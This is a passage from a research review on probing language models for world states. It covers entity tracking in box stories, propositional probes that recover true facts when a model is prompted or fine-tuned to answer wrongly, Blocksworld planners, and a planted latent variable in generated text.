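Even this wouldn't reveal when the probe, rather than the model, does the tracking. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) used simple stories in which people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B located the objects correctly 42.0% of the time. A more elaborate decoder first worked out where each person was and who held each object, carrying this information from sentence to sentence. It then applied the rule that an object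 moves with its holder and otherwise stays put, and was right 98.1% of the time. Its intermediate answers were just as accurate at the moments when something changed.

But when Liu gave this decoder only the input embeddings of each sentence, which the model looks up before any processing, the decoder scored 98.5%. It could evidently track the story by itself, so its success is almost no evidence that the model does.

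### True facts behind false answers

A world-state target is most useful when a model's answers are wrong and a researcher wants to know whether the model also represented the situation wrongly. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) tested this on Tulu 2, a model with 13 billion parameters. Each text they used gives the country, job and favourite food of two people, six facts in all.

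Propositional probes read each fact in two stages. First, linear probes check every token for a name, country, job or food. They may find "Greg", "Laura", "nurse" and "physicist", but they don't show who has which job. The second stage uses a part of the activations that links words belonging together. If Greg is the nurse, the activations for "Greg" in this part resemble those for "nurse" more than those for "physicist". The method pairs each job, country and food with the name whose activations are most similar in this part.

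To find this part, Feng and colleagues took a text with two facts and erased the links, so that the model could only guess which fact belonged to whom. They then pushed a name's activations by a small vector x and an attribute's by a small vector y. Write F(x,y) for the probability of a correct answer, which is 0.5 without any push. It rises only if x and y restore a link, so the matrix of second derivatives

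H = ∂²F/∂x∂y

shows which pairs of directions carry the links. Fifty of the model's 5,120 dimensions were enough. Exchanging two names' activations in those dimensions made the model give each person the other's country.

The researchers trained the probes on fixed templates and tested them on new templates, short stories and Spanish translations of the stories. They also compared the probes with asking the model directly. The score is the number of facts that appear in both the true list and the recovered list, divided by the number that appear in either. If each list has six facts and they share four, they contain eight different facts between them, and the score is 4/8, or 0.5.

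For the first three rows of the "misled" columns, the researchers put the sentence "Always answer the opposite" before the text. For the last row, they fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts.

| Text | Model's answers | Probes | Model's answers, misled | Probes, misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
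| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, after fine-tuning | | | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The model's answers were at least as good as the probes' when nothing interfered and much worse when something did. If a researcher had used the misled model's answers as the relevance variable, a probe trained on them would have learned to report the wrong countries and jobs, and would have scored well for it. The researcher would need the true facts to show that those answers were false.

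An output-based measure would still count the true facts as important, since a model needs some information about the right answer to give the opposite one. There are also easier ways to recover these facts, since the text states all of them, such as deleting the misleading sentence and asking again. The probes are more useful when the fault is in the model's weights, as it was after the fine-tuning.

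In a third test, the texts gave two people's genders and jobs, and the model answered less accurately when these went against a stereotype. A method that read the links directly was also less accurate on those texts, but the difference was smaller. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias affects both how the model represents the text and how it answers from that representation. They needed the true state as a reference to separate these two faults.

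### Correct answers without a stored state

Unlike those texts, the ones studied in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describe facts that change. Each text first lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes changes to them. In one example, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the clock and the jar in Box 2. A watch is then put into Box 1, the jar is removed from Box 2, and the apple is moved to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should continue with the peach, the watch and the apple.

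A model that kept a full record would represent the contents of every box by the last word. Tang and colleagues tested this on CodeLlama-13B with two sets of linear probes at that word. The global probes predicted which box each object was in, if any. The local probes predicted only whether an object was in the queried box. On objects that the text had mentioned, the global probes were right less than 30% of the time, where chance was about 12%. The local probes were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was about 50%.

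The probes for Box 1's earlier contents did best in about the same layers as the probes for its final contents, but with lower accuracy. If the model had updated the contents one change at a time, with each layer adding the next change, the earlier contents should have been easiest to read in earlier layers. The words that describe each change also didn't contain a readable, updated list of the affected box's contents.

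Further experiments suggest that the model answers without such a record by looking up the box's contents only when it reaches the question. Attention heads then look back to the places where the text mentions Box 1, and the model raises the scores of the objects it finds there. If the text includes an instruction to remove the jar, the model adds a mark to the word "jar" that later lowers the jar's score as an answer.

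The models attach the removal mark to the object, whichever box it was in, so Tang and colleagues predicted errors that the usual tests don't reveal. For instance, if the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
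| Removes one of two identical objects in different boxes | 56% | 27% |
| Removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark at the best single layer restored the missing object in 66% of the smaller model's errors of the first kind and 73% of the second, but only 24% of the third. Tang and colleagues attribute the third kind partly to the order of events, which the mark doesn't record. A model that kept an accurate list for each box would make none of these errors. The larger model's 1% suggests that it handles order better. Neither model is recent, so newer ones may track boxes differently.

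These findings make it harder to choose a representation to probe. In the game experiments, T was usually the vector at one layer and one position. But if a language model gathers the contents of a box only when asked about that box, no single position needs to hold the whole state. T could instead be the activations at every position, but these include the full text, so a flexible decoder can do the tracking itself, as Liu's did. A better option is to ask about each box in turn and probe for its contents at the end of the question. This measures what the model can work out about each box, but doesn't show that it has worked out all of them at once.

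Even when a probe can decode a fact at some position, the model may not use it there. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on descriptions of several characters. Probes applied at the words about one character could also decode the traits of the previous character. For example, if the text says that Alice is tall and then that Bob is cool, a probe at the words about Bob can also decode that Alice is tall.

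The researchers then replaced activations with those from a text with different traits or names. To change the answer to whether anyone was tall, they had to replace the activations on Alice's words; replacing those on Bob's had almost no effect. But the copy on Bob's words mattered when the question was who came after Alice. An edit can therefore fail because the researcher tested it with the wrong question, even though the model uses the information to answer others.

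Tang and colleagues found a similar gap for removals. Their probes detected an object's removal from a box slightly more accurately at the box's number than at the object's name, but only erasing the mark at the name changed the answer. If they had relied on probe accuracy, they would have chosen the wrong position.

### Plans that are valid but unlikely

Planning problems also provide a known state. In Blocksworld, a robot arm stacks blocks, and a program can check whether each action is allowed. The arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on plans for Blocksworld and for a delivery problem called Logistics. The models solved about 99% of new problems of the same size.

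Emami and colleagues stopped each plan at a random point and tried every possible next action, valid or not. Linear probes on the activations for these actions separated the valid actions from the invalid ones almost perfectly, with F1 scores of about 1.0. The researchers also checked how often the model gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one.

| Plans used for fine-tuning | Blocksworld | Logistics |
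|---|---|---|
| Random valid actions | 80% | 82% |
| Random valid actions that never return to an earlier state | 36% | 33% |
| Efficient plans from a planning program | 9% | 4% |

Probes show that the models in the last row contain information about which actions are valid, even though their probabilities barely reflect it. Part of this gap arises because the models were trained only on actions that led efficiently to a goal, which rewarded them for giving a valid detour as little probability as an invalid action. Othello networks trained on championship games have the same difficulty with legal but bad moves.

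The two tests also differ in difficulty. A single misplaced action spoils the ranking for a whole plan, while the probes are scored on each action separately. The probes also use activations from after the model has processed the action, whereas the probabilities are computed beforehand. So the comparison supports using the world state as the target when testing what a model represents, but it doesn't show that the model already represented an action as valid when it ranked that action wrongly.

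Other probes, trained to read the state itself, detected almost perfectly whether the arm was empty but did poorly at detecting which block was on which. The poor result is odd, because a model can't judge the action "unstack A from B" without knowing whether A is on B. It may look up the relation only when an action names the two blocks, much as the box models look up a box's contents when a question names it. Emami and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that most pairs of blocks aren't stacked and a probe learns less well when one label is rare. They didn't edit the activations, so they can't say whether the planners use what the probes read.

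A good probe score also does not guarantee good plans. The models trained on unrestricted random actions in problems with three to five blocks reached none of the goals in problems with six to ten blocks, even though the probes for valid actions still worked well there.

### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

Text about boxes and blocks is very artificial. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) instead hides a known variable in text that looks more like web text. Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short documents while a program pushed its activations along one of eight directions taken from a sparse autoencoder. The directions formed a ring. At each token, the program kept the same direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. A small transformer then learned to predict the documents without any information about the directions.

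Jerpelea knew the rules of the ring and the writer's token probabilities under each direction, and so could calculate the correct belief state after every token. A linear map from the small transformer's activations explained 49% of the variation in these beliefs. The map's most likely direction was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the correct beliefs and 12.5% for chance.

Much of this success doesn't depend on learning the ring. Jerpelea trained another transformer on documents in which the program could jump from any direction to any other. On the ring documents, its activations explained 41% of the variation. The difference of 8 points is the best estimate of how much learning the ring adds. The two transformers did equally well before the first switch in a document, when knowledge of the ring can't help.

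The method brings belief-state experiments closer to natural language, but the known variable is still one the researcher added. It doesn't provide labels for the people, places and events the documents describe.

### What carries over from games

The basic procedure carries over well to language models. A program can supply the true state for a story as it does for a board, and researchers can edit the activations and check whether the answers change accordingly. Just as Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" and "yours", Qwen3-32B represents traits differently for the current character and the previous one. A probe that looked for a single fixed direction for "tall" could therefore miss one of the two representations.

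A complete state is much harder to define for a story than for an Othello board, because a text leaves most of its world unspecified. Li, Nye and Andreas therefore labelled each statement about TextWorld as true, false or unknown. For example, whether an old key fits a certain door may be unknown until the player learns more. The relevance variable is then the set of situations consistent with the text, which is like a belief state without the probabilities.

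Text can also be false. A legal list of Othello moves always determines the true board, but someone may write in a letter that Greg is a nurse when he is a pilot. For a propositional probe, "nurse" would be the correct output because the probe's target is the situation described in the text. To find out whether a model represents Greg's real job, a researcher needs labels from outside the text. These labels are hardest to get for facts that people can't check, and for those facts the model's concepts may also not match ours.

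Researchers can test an Othello probe on the same kind of games that the network learned from, but they usually train language probes on artificial texts and hope that the probes work on natural ones. Feng and colleagues' probes recovered all six facts in 97% of the templates, 55% of the stories and 26% of the Spanish translations. The researchers could measure this decline only because a program had chosen the facts before the stories were written. A person would have to label the facts by hand in a text written for another purpose.
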